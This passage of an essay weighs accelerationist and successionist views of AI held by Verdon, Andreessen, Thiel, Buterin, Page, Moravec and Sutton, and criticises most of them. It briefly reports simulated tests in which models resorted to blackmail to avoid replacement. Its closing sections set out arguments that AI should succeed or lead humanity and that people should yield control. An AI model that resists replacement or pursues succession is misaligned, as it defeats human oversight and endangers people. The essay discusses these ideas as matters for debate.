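Verdon's best reply is that selection also acts on values. He told Hsu that being an accelerationist gives a person "a literal evolutionary advantage". On this view, optimists build useful things, earn money and status, and spread their ideas and genes, while a pessimist who moves to a bunker passes on neither. In the long run, only people who value growth will be left.

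This point deserves to be taken seriously, because a moral code that causes its followers to die out has a defect. The Shakers, an American sect that gave up sex, have only a handful of members left.

However, it is far from clear that enthusiasm for technology is the value that will survive. When Verdon said that people could refuse to pursue a larger civilisation, Hsu joked that they could always join the Amish. The Amish population doubles roughly every twenty years, while most technologically advanced countries have too few births to replace their populations. Verdon could answer that the Amish rely on the peace and medicine of the country around them, and that ideas spread without children. Both points are fair, but they show how hard it is to predict which values will survive.

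Winning wouldn't make those values right, just as beating humans wouldn't make Land's machines better than us. Verdon can insist that whatever lasts is good, but he chose that value rather than deriving it from an equation.

### The case without the physics

Verdon's politics depends very little on the thermodynamics. The argument for variety and against central control is good without it, and the economist Friedrich Hayek made much of that argument in the 1940s.

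Nobody at the top of a large society can know enough to run it well, because knowledge is scattered among millions of people and some of it gets lost or distorted each time a subordinate reports to a superior. Verdon adds that total surveillance wouldn't fix this, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models simple enough for a human to understand. People in charge also tend to make things uniform so that they are easier to manage, which removes the alternatives they will need if the plan fails. Finally, when power is centralised, anyone who captures the centre controls the whole society.

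Soviet biology is a grim example. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and because the state controlled the institutes, it imposed his mistake on the whole country. Geneticists lost their jobs, and some were killed or died in prison. If the country had had many independent universities, Lysenko might have ruined only one department.

The history of AI also supports Verdon. For years most researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, and Geoffrey Hinton was one of the few who kept working on them. A world committee for AI would probably have cut off his funding. Similarly, nobody yet knows which safety methods will keep advanced systems under control, so it would be foolish to let one agency choose for everyone.

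Verdon thinks the greatest danger from AI is a large gap in capability, because a company or country far ahead of the rest could predict and dominate them. He therefore wants to spread AI widely, mainly through open-source models. In Hsu's version of the argument, a slowdown has to be worldwide, since otherwise a country such as Singapore could carry on and win. That would take a world government, and whoever ran it could control everyone else. Verdon added that such power attracts people who want it, however decent the government's founders are. He called Anthropic's Dario Amodei a good person who was too slow to see that others might take over what he had built.

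People would be very tempted to seize a safety agency that controlled all advanced AI, and anyone who wants to regulate AI should have an answer to this risk.

### When one failure affects everyone

Hsu suggested the obvious reply, that people worried about AI would accept as much variety as possible so long as the chance of disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because the rare, extreme events planners want to remove are also the source of great inventions.

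But extreme events can be extremely good or extremely bad, and rules can treat the two differently. Aircraft makers have to show that a new design is safe, and they still moved from propellers to jets. Verdon is right that such rules have drawbacks. Safety rules have made nuclear power slower and more expensive to build, and some of that caution was probably a mistake.

Variety works in evolution and in markets because most failures are small. A failed start-up costs its investors some money, and everyone else learns from it. If a failure could kill everyone, each extra experiment adds to the danger. If fifty laboratories each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them would cause one is about 40 per cent. Nobody knows the figure for AI, and it may be far lower, but adding laboratories can't reduce this kind of risk unless they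 also make each other safer.

Spreading AI widely reduces the danger that somebody will use it to rule and increases the danger of an accident or an attack. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether defence keeps up with attack. Wide access is fairly safe if AI helps people patch software as fast as others can break into it. But if AI helps one person design a virus faster than everyone else can make a vaccine, giving everyone equal access doesn't balance attack and defence.

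The world government may not be necessary either. Countries inspect one another's nuclear material without sharing a government, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. These controls will weaken as people learn to build powerful systems with less equipment, so Verdon's worry about having to police every basement may become more reasonable.

Verdon also says that a world that stopped accelerating would be helpless when the next big asteroid came. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once every 100 million years, so the chance of one hitting during a ten-year pause is about one in ten million. This risk is almost no reason to hurry, though it is a reason not to stop forever.

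Most importantly, the case for variety doesn't justify speed. Training the largest models costs so much that only a few companies can compete, and in a race they have good reason to copy whatever works best now. A slower industry might well produce a wider range of ideas. Someone could accept everything Verdon says about central control and still want strict liability for accidents, public money for unusual research, and slower development.

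### Verdon's position in 2026

By the Manifold interview in July 2026, Verdon was describing e/acc as one side of an argument that was ready for a synthesis. He had created the Beff Jezos persona as a counterweight to the safety-minded AI laboratories, and he now wanted to talk to the people he calls doomers. He still joked at their expense, saying he asks them whether they have an anxiety disorder. He also said that people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely. Here he was using Land's idea of hyperstition as a reason to stop worrying.

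Verdon said he broadly agreed with the Trump administration's AI policy, which he saw as leaning towards deregulation. But he thought a recent clash between the administration and Anthropic proved the danger of concentration. By his account, the company had built a uniquely powerful model and then lost control of how the government used it.

He thinks people should consider how to fit human culture to the survival of machines, as well as the other way round. He told Hsu that present systems have little or no interest in their own survival, and that if they acquire one, people who talk of unplugging them and bombing data centres may start the war they fear. His claim about present systems is too reassuring, because in simulated tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail when they learned that someone planned to replace them.

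His physics has also changed. In the interview he relied heavily on Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who thinks living things persist by predicting their surroundings and avoiding surprise. Verdon is working with people from Friston's circle and hopes to publish peer-reviewed papers. These may be more careful than the notes, but they will have to separate two meanings of "free energy". In Friston's theory, organisms minimise free energy, which measures roughly how badly they predict what they sense. Verdon wants civilisation to capture the free energy in sunlight and fuel. The two have similar formulas, but an organism that is good at minimising the first need not try to capture more of the second.

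Verdon also has a business interest in faster AI. He gave up a secure career in quantum computing to co-found Extropic, which raised $14.1 million in its first large funding round in 2023. It designs chips that work with probabilities instead of fixed ones and zeros, and he hopes they will run AI on far less energy. The company would benefit from an AI boom and be hurt by strict limits on computing. He is open about this, and his beliefs may have led him to start Extropic rather than the other way around. If the chips work, they could give many more people access to powerful AI, and governments would find it harder to control AI by tracking who buys today's chips.

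## Andreessen's manifesto and the argument from stagnation

Marc Andreessen put the Beff Jezos account first on the list of "patron saints" that closes his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 16 October 2023. Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and now runs a large venture capital firm with Ben Horowitz. In the manifesto, he takes the idea of a techno-capital machine from Land and some of his tone from e/acc, but leaves out nearly all of Verdon's physics. He argues instead that a society that stops growing falls into internal conflict.

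### Cheap goods and lives saved

Much of the manifesto is the ordinary welfare case for technology, stated emphatically. Andreessen credits technology with relieving hunger, darkness and cold, and hopes that machines will make physical goods as cheap as pencils. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that people who create a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its value and the rest goes to everyone else.

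Andreessen's most aggressive line is also a claim about welfare. He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". Murder normally requires intent, but he is right that people will die because of delay if AI is going to produce cures.

Whether delaying AI is worth any deaths it causes depends on how much the delay would improve safety. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year delay caused all of those deaths, which is far more than any doctor would expect. With about 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average, so the delay would still be worth it. If the delay didn't improve safety, nothing would offset those deaths. Andreessen doesn't discuss this tradeoff. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade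 "demoralization campaign" against technology and life.

### Supermen and last men

The other half of the manifesto is about what people should admire. Andreessen believes in adventure, conquering dragons and "leaps into the unknown". He calls humans the apex predator, adapts Marinetti on struggle, and says that his readers are conquerors, not victims. In a section titled "Becoming Technological Supermen", he sets the fairly modest goals of getting a technical education, picking up practical skills and learning to lead teams.

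Andreessen names Nietzsche's last man as an enemy and quotes the passage at length, including the lines about everyone wanting the same and being the same. Earlier in the manifesto, he approvingly quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coca-Cola, and adds that the same is true of the browser, the smartphone and the chatbot. His approval of this sameness gives some support to Low's charge that technologists are themselves last men. Andreessen could answer that cheap comforts free people for greater things, as Nietzsche hoped science would.

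Many of Andreessen's conclusions don't depend on his heroic language. Someone who cares only about welfare can favour free markets, more nuclear power and quick approval of AI tools that find cancers. They would also want to know the risks, because accidents reduce welfare just as delays do.

Other conclusions in Andreessen's manifesto do depend on its vitalist claims. Two examples are that risk is good in itself and that people should drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", whatever they would use them for. The clearest case is his rejection of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". A welfare economist might be satisfied if machines produced plenty and everyone received a fair share, but Andreessen would not be, because he thinks people are meant to be useful, productive and proud.

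He also needs Nietzsche to diagnose his opponents. He writes that people captured by bad ideas suffer from ressentiment and need help to find their way out. This diagnosis doesn't follow from anything about the price of goods, and it gives him a reason not to answer his opponents. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, identified two other weaknesses. Andreessen says that his philosophy is neither political nor utopian, but he names socialism and statism as enemies and promises material abundance for everyone.

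### Why a society might need growth

Andreessen asserts that societies "grow or die" but gives little argument for it. One can build a better argument from his text and the work of economists who share his worry about stagnation.

The argument from stagnation starts from the claim that when income per person doesn't grow, one group can gain only if another loses, so politics turns into a fight over shares. If income per person grows by 2 per cent a year, it doubles in about 35 years, and most groups can get richer without taking anything from the others. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman supported this with historical evidence that Americans tended to become more tolerant and generous when most of them were getting richer, and less so when living standards stalled. His main exception was the Depression of the 1930s, because it produced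 the New Deal.

Andreessen also thinks that some people will always want to conquer something, and that markets give them a harmless way to do it. He sees technology as the last open frontier, at least on Earth. If it is closed, he argues, the same people will go into politics, where they can win only by beating somebody.

Caution also tends to build up. An official who approves a dangerous drug may lose his job, but nobody blames an official who delays a good one, because the patients who die waiting don't know it could have saved them. People are hired to enforce each new rule, and they rarely recommend repealing it. After a generation, the engineers who knew how to build a banned technology have retired, and their successors are used to asking permission first.

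Together, these points imply that a country that slows AI, its main new source of growth, would become more quarrelsome and timid, as well as poorer than it might have been. A person can find this worrying without admiring war or despising the weak.

### Growth and trust

"Grow or die" is false as stated, because societies lasted for thousands of years with little growth, though they were poor and often violent. Andreessen's manifesto opens with a quotation from Marian Tupy, who writes that humans lived as foragers for their first 290,000 years and that progress stayed painfully slow for thousands of years after they took up farming.

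The milder claim, that growth makes people get on better, is more plausible and has mixed support. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the share of people who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018, while output per person more than doubled. Kim Mannemar Sønderskov and Peter Thisted Dinesen found that trust in Denmark rose from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009, although the Danish economy grew no faster than the American one. They attribute much of the rise to education and better public institutions.

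Friedman could fairly reply that typical American families gained much less than the average suggests, so their experience was closer to stagnation. But this would mean that the benefit comes from growth that most people share.

Japan is the usual example of a rich country that stagnated. Its total output has barely grown since the 1990s, yet it remains peaceful and orderly, and its people live long lives. But Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao found that between 1998 and 2019 Japan's output per working-age adult grew about as fast as America's, and that total output hardly rose because the country was ageing. So Japan shows that a society can do without growth in its total output, but not what would happen if people's own prospects stopped improving.

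Slowing AI wouldn't stop all growth. Based on The New Yorker's figure, well over half of American growth in 2025 came from sources other than the AI build-out.

### What nuclear power shows about caution

Andreessen's main example of excessive caution is nuclear power. He calls the failure to build it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence it is safe.

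Andreessen is largely right about the harm from limiting nuclear power. The research site Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. When Germany closed reactors after 2011, fossil fuels replaced much of their output. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

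His history is less reliable. He says that activists invented the precautionary principle to stop nuclear power, whereas historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s. American utilities also began cancelling reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast, though regulation added to their difficulties.

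The example of nuclear power supports the claim that caution builds up, since several countries that stopped building reactors found it very hard to start again. It is a weaker guide to AI. Physicists understood how a reactor could fail, and even the worst accident left the rest of the world able to learn from it. The same science produced the bomb, which governments never let companies develop and sell. Few people who regret the caution about reactors wish there had been less caution about bombs. Anyone who uses nuclear power as a precedent has to say whether the most capable AI systems are more like the reactor or the weapon.

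### Thiel and the world state

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, takes the worry about caution much further. In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Thiel said that progress outside computing had been slow since about 1970 and that people should take many more risks. He had modest expectations for AI, comparing it with the internet of the late 1990s and saying it might add about one percentage point a year to growth for ten or fifteen years. He wanted it mainly because he saw little else going on. When Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated long enough that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes.

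Thiel developed the political side that autumn in four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition rules before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he described a modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", who takes power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. He called Nick Bostrom, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg legionnaires of the Antichrist because, in his view, they argue for a world government to stop science. According to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary on an effective altruism forum, he expects this government to be stagnant and sees AI as the only promising way to avoid stagnation.

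The argument doesn't depend on the theology. It shares Hsu and Verdon's claim that a worldwide slowdown would take a world government, and adds a reason people might agree to one. Frightened people accept government powers they would otherwise refuse, and governments seldom give such powers back. Nobody could flee a bad world government the way people can flee a bad national one, and there would be no rival governments to expose its mistakes.

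This is a serious danger, and many of the people Thiel attacks agree. Bostrom has long counted a permanent global tyranny among the catastrophes to avoid. But history gives some reason to think that fear leads to world government less easily than Thiel suggests. After Hiroshima, prominent physicists told the public that the choice was "one world or none". The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the Soviet Union refused, and no world state formed. Countries instead agreed to treaties and inspections, and they avoided nuclear war with a good deal of luck.

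Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. That is a reason for suspicion, but a belief that serves Thiel's financial interests could still be true. Lichtenberg's better objection is that if regulators are servants of the Antichrist, even unwitting ones, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Douthat suggested that an Antichrist would find Palantir's surveillance software useful. A world state would need such tools far more than essays about AI risk, but Thiel said only that he didn't think he was building anything of the kind.

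Thiel has since become more combative. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes two closed lectures in Nashville in September and October 2026. Thiel said there that Barack Obama and the pope were using AI's unpopularity to boost their own popularity, and that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI. By then Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run companies that compete with Amodei's, had backed his call for a slower pace, and it had not taken a world government to persuade them.

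### Whether wages follow the machines

Andreessen promises that the techno-capital machine "works for us", and his evidence is mostly about wages. He argues that wages rise because markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity and technology raises productivity. He cites 300 years of history as proof.

The theory has a gap because marginal productivity, the extra output from one more worker, can fall while average output per worker rises. Suppose a warehouse replaces 90 of its 100 packers with robots. Output per remaining worker jumps, but an eleventh packer might add almost nothing, so nobody will pay much to hire one.

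The history is also more complicated than Andreessen says. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. British workers in 1900 were far better off than their great-grandparents, but wages took longer than most working lives to catch up.

Recent American figures show something similar on a small scale. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies invested heavily in AI, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), reported that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, close to the average since the Second World War. The country is not stagnating, but for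 now building AI is adding more visibly to growth than using it is.

Workers are getting a smaller share of the total. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in that quarter. The year 2026 may become the first since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half.

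Average pay can rise while labour's share of output falls, because pay per hour is roughly output per hour multiplied by that share. If output per hour rises by 2.1 per cent while the share falls from 50 to 49.5 per cent, pay still rises by about 1.1 per cent. AI can't be the main cause of the long decline in the share, which was about 58 per cent in 1970 and fell for decades before chatbots were widely used.

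Jobs have not disappeared either. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction" but expects effects on entry-level work. In *Charts of the Week*, the newsletter of Andreessen's firm, Sternstein (2026) wrote that fear of an AI jobs apocalypse had faded since May. His evidence was the number of news reports, which does not measure what happens to workers.

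These figures matter to the argument from stagnation because growth is supposed to prevent fights over how wealth is shared, and it can do that only if most people expect to gain. On midterm election day in November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Their reasons included electricity bills and noise, but the fastest growth in years clearly hadn't given them much goodwill towards the industry behind it.

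### Being useful when machines can do everything

A deeper problem with the manifesto is that Andreessen wants people to be useful and proud of it, but also wants an AI that can solve any problem. If that AI eventually does all useful work better and more cheaply, people will lose the usefulness he thinks they need. This is harder for him to resolve than for someone who values only welfare, because he has ruled out living comfortably on a state income.

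His answer is comparative advantage, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Imagine that in one hour an AI system can produce either 100 designs or 20 care plans for patients, while a person can produce one of either. The AI is better at both, but its owner gives up five designs for each care plan it makes, while the person gives up only one. If they trade three designs for one care plan, both benefit. The owner gives up three designs for the plan instead of five, and the person gets three designs for an hour's work instead of one.

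So there is something worth paying a person to do, even when a machine is better at everything. Andreessen adds that human wants are infinite, so the work will never run out.

The argument's weakness is that a person can keep a comparative advantage and a job but earn too little to live on. Nobody will pay a person more for a care plan than the AI's version costs. If the AI writes 20 care plans an hour and costs $400 an hour to rent, each plan costs $20, so a person who writes one an hour can earn up to $20 an hour. If the AI costs $2 an hour to rent, that person can earn at most 10 cents an hour.

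Horses also had a comparative advantage, but their number in the United States fell from over 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries had made their work worth less than their feed.

Human wages therefore depend on AI remaining scarce. The economics writer Noah Smith defended Andreessen's side on this ground in 2024, arguing that computing power will always be limited, so people will save it for the jobs where it does the most good and leave the rest to humans. He admitted that this could fail if data centres bid up the price of the energy that people need to live, and suggested that governments might then have to limit data centres. Andreessen can't easily use this defence, because he wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", and the closer he gets to that goal, the less his argument from comparative advantage protects wages.

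Infinite wants don't solve the problem, since machines could satisfy the new wants too, except where customers want a human to do the work. Crowds still watch chess players who would lose to a phone, and many patients will want a human nurse. Such jobs might employ a lot of people, who could take pride in them. But these workers would be carers or performers, not the conquerors of nature whom the manifesto celebrates.

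Andreessen also puts great hope in AI that makes people themselves more capable. Studies of skill can test whether it does. If it does, people might stay useful for a long time, but only while a person with an AI does better than the AI alone.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to the manifesto in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed with much of the manifesto. He thought that technology had done enormous good and that delay usually does more harm than people notice. But he made an exception for AI, because he saw it as a new kind of mind that may exceed ours. He put the chance that it would kill everyone at about 10 per cent.

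Buterin mainly argues that people can choose which technologies to speed up. He favours those that make defending easier than attacking, and calls this approach d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, software that engineers can prove free of certain flaws, and tools that let ordinary users add corrections to misleading posts. He thinks easily defended places tend to be freer, and cites mountainous Switzerland as an example. Better defence would also give governments less excuse for total surveillance, a benefit that should appeal to Thiel.

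In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin added proposals in case superintelligence arrives soon. He would start with legal liability for AI's users, deployers and developers. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and the signatures would work for every chip or for none. The all-or-nothing rule is clever because it would prevent anyone from shutting down a rival's chips while running their own.

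Buterin offers people other ambitious projects, such as ending airborne disease, so slowing one kind of AI doesn't condemn anybody to the life of a last man. Andreessen leaves this option out when he presents a choice between acceleration and stagnation.

D/acc has its own difficulties. Many tools work for both sides, since a program that finds flaws in software helps attackers as much as defenders. Defence also tends to pay less than attack or entertainment, and Buterin accepts that much of it would need public or charitable money. Clean air and secure software might do little against a machine much smarter than the people who built those defences, which is presumably why he added the pause. The pause needs international bodies with real power, which partly revives Thiel's worry, although bodies that can only stop every chip at once would be poorly equipped for tyranny.

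### What Andreessen has done since

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. The encyclopaedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires helped turn Andreessen towards Trump. Andreessen has put more emphasis on AI, telling the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden's officials had said they would allow only a few large companies to develop it.

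Andreessen and Horowitz have since each given $25 million to Leading the Future, according to Stan. This network of campaign groups started in August 2025 with about $100 million and favors light regulation, with one national set of rules that would override state laws. Anthropic backs an opposing group, Public First, which campaigns for stronger safeguards. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and their leading figures gave over $180 million in total before the 2026 midterms.

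Leading the Future got little for its money. It spent more than $8.1 million in a Democratic congressional primary against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, two linked groups spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in races where the two industries' money could have made a difference, most of it went to losing candidates.

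The demand for one national rulebook is in tension with the manifesto, where Andreessen praises decentralisation and says that the centre knows nothing. States that try different rules are running the kind of experiment he recommends in markets, though he can argue that a start-up can't afford lawyers for fifty sets of rules while Google can.

Andreessen's firm reposted a podcast episode about the manifesto in January 2026, but he now sounds less excited about AI itself. Andreessen, who co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on jobs and productivity, told a San Francisco conference that AI's economic effects would disappoint both "utopians and the doomers" (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). Health care, education and housing are "not legally allowed to have rapid change", he said, so "we may just continue to stagnate". The head of a large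 hospital group offered some evidence against this at the same conference, saying that AI that writes up appointments was already saving some of its doctors two to four hours a day.

If Andreessen is right about these sectors, he has weakened his own case against slowing AI. In 2023 he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. But by his 2026 account, building codes, medical licences and limits on competition would keep much of the economy from making full use of a smarter model. A government that feared stagnation could start by loosening those rules, and still require the few companies at the frontier to prove that their systems are safe.

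## Sutton, Page and the argument that AI should succeed humanity

Andreessen expects machines to keep working for people, whereas successionists are content for AI to take humanity's place. Some successionists hope people will live on comfortably in a world run by machines, and others would accept human extinction. Both groups think that being human gives nobody a special claim to the future.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

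The best-known expression of this view comes from a private argument in 2015 between Google's co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who were then friends. Musk testified about it on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that Page predicted AI would bring utopia and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The term, usually spelled "speciesist", comes from the animal rights movement and means someone who unfairly prefers their own species. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes Musk as testifying that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived.

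Musk isn't a neutral witness, because he wanted to show that he had helped found OpenAI to protect humanity. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". Page doesn't seem to have given a public account of his own.

The physicist Max Tegmark is a second witness to Page's views. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* adds, citing the same book, that Page thought it wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted the best minds to win. So there is good evidence of Page's general view, but Musk is the only source for the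 remark about extinction.

Musk may have changed sides. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) quotes the post and several alarmed replies in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us, though he didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

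### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the case in much more detail in *Mind Children* (1988). Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his claim that our genes, after competing for four billion years, "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing a species that can build its own replacement.

Moravec argues that genes once carried nearly everything one generation passed to the next. Culture now carries a growing share, in language, books and tools, but it still depends on human bodies. When machines can maintain and improve culture by themselves, it will no longer depend on our genes. In his view, the machines will be our children because they will inherit our knowledge.

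He also imagined how some people could join them. A robot surgeon would copy a conscious patient's brain into a computer, one thin layer at a time, checking at each step that the patient noticed no difference. In a later book, *Robot* (1999), he wrote that humanity should give its mind children every advantage and bow out when it could no longer contribute.

### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton turned this kind of forecast into an explicit argument. In September 2025 he spelled out his four tenets from the conference in China in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). As premises, they are:

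1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. People who had greatly improved their own minds would therefore count as successors. He also said that the outcome could be good or bad. Patel accepted all four premises but still wanted to know which outcome we would get.

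There is no world government, but people have restrained some technologies without one. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Many countries separately banned human cloning, and most scientists disapproved of it. AI is harder to restrain because people expect it to bring far more money and power, though the most advanced systems still depend on a few companies with enormous data centres.

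Nothing suggests that human ability is a natural ceiling. Patel pointed out that AlphaGo could beat any human at Go, and that its successor AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo every time. It is less certain that researchers will understand the minds they build. Companies make current systems by training huge networks whose behavior they can only partly explain, so people might reach superintelligence without understanding how intelligence works.

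The premise about power is too simple. Physicists built the atomic bomb, but politicians decided where to drop it. Sutton can reply that the gap between a superintelligence and a politician would be more like the gap between people and other animals. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that when Sutton discussed successors at a Toronto conference in 2023, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told him that history has virtually no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But people hunted the moa, giant flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries of settling New Zealand. A large enough gap in intelligence can be dangerous, but AI systems also need access to money, factories and weapons, and for now people decide whether to give it to them.

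### What inevitability leaves open

Land and Verdon also argue from inevitability. Even if Sutton's premises are all true, they contain no dates, and "eventually" could mean ten years or three hundred. The fact that something will happen eventually isn't a reason to make it happen sooner.

If succession is inevitable, it is also unclear why anyone should urge people to bring it about. Ancient philosophers called a similar puzzle the lazy argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to call a doctor and to recover because you did. A successionist can likewise say that AI will take over partly because successionists will persuade people to build it. But then, as with hyperstition, the outcome depends on what people decide, and opponents have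 just as much reason to try to persuade people not to build it.

A better reply is that succession is coming anyway, and that advocating it affects how it happens. At the Toronto conference, Sutton argued that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that they might eventually assert themselves as our successors. If he is right, a society that has learned to cooperate with them will probably fare better than one that has tried to hold them down. This gives him a good reason to speak up. It also means that how succession happens is still undecided, and anyone who cares about that may want more time to get it right.

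Some people who build AI feel they have no choice. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule us all. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but that nobody could stop superintelligence now. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Teslo's later remark that some in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. A rule for the whole industry could be that force, and Amodei apparently favours one. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he has published a second essay on pacing the most advanced AI, with a five-part plan for legislation.

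### Courage, pride and the age of design

Sutton's call for people to embrace AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure is separate from his forecast. It relies on a history of the universe that he described to Patel, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. In his account, life is now giving rise to designed things, including minds that can design other minds. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, so parents can make an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it deliberately. Sutton thinks we should be proud of beginning this stage.

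Someone could find this grand picture moving without accepting its conclusion. A later stage isn't better just because it comes later. Sutton also treats understanding as the defining feature of the new age, and by that standard the builders of current AI have not fully reached it. They would have more to be proud of if they learned how their systems worked before giving those systems power. His call for courage also seems to concede that there is something to fear, since courage requires danger.

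Sutton told Patel that it feels like a choice whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them as strangers. Patel answered that calling them family wouldn't settle much, because the Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

### The case for welcoming an heir

The argument for succession is much more appealing when it begins with values rather than forecasts. Most people accept that how much someone matters depends on what they can feel, think and do, not on their ancestry. If gentle, thoughtful aliens landed here, we would have no right to treat them as objects, and a mind made of silicon should get the same consideration.

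No one expects the distant future to belong to people exactly like us, either. Our descendants in a million years may differ from us as much as we differ from our apelike ancestors, and few people regret that those ancestors gave way to us. AIs are descendants of a kind, because people build them and train them on human writing. Good parents teach their children, let them go free, and are glad when their children surpass them. So if AIs become wiser, kinder and more creative than we are, we should let them lead.

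Yielding would also be a relief. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) describes "the lure of surrender", the temptation to give up responsibility for healing a world that humans have run badly.

Sutton goes further. Landymore, reporting on a Wall Street Journal essay, quotes him as saying that there is nothing sacred about humans, and that if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, it would be OK for us to go. He also asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

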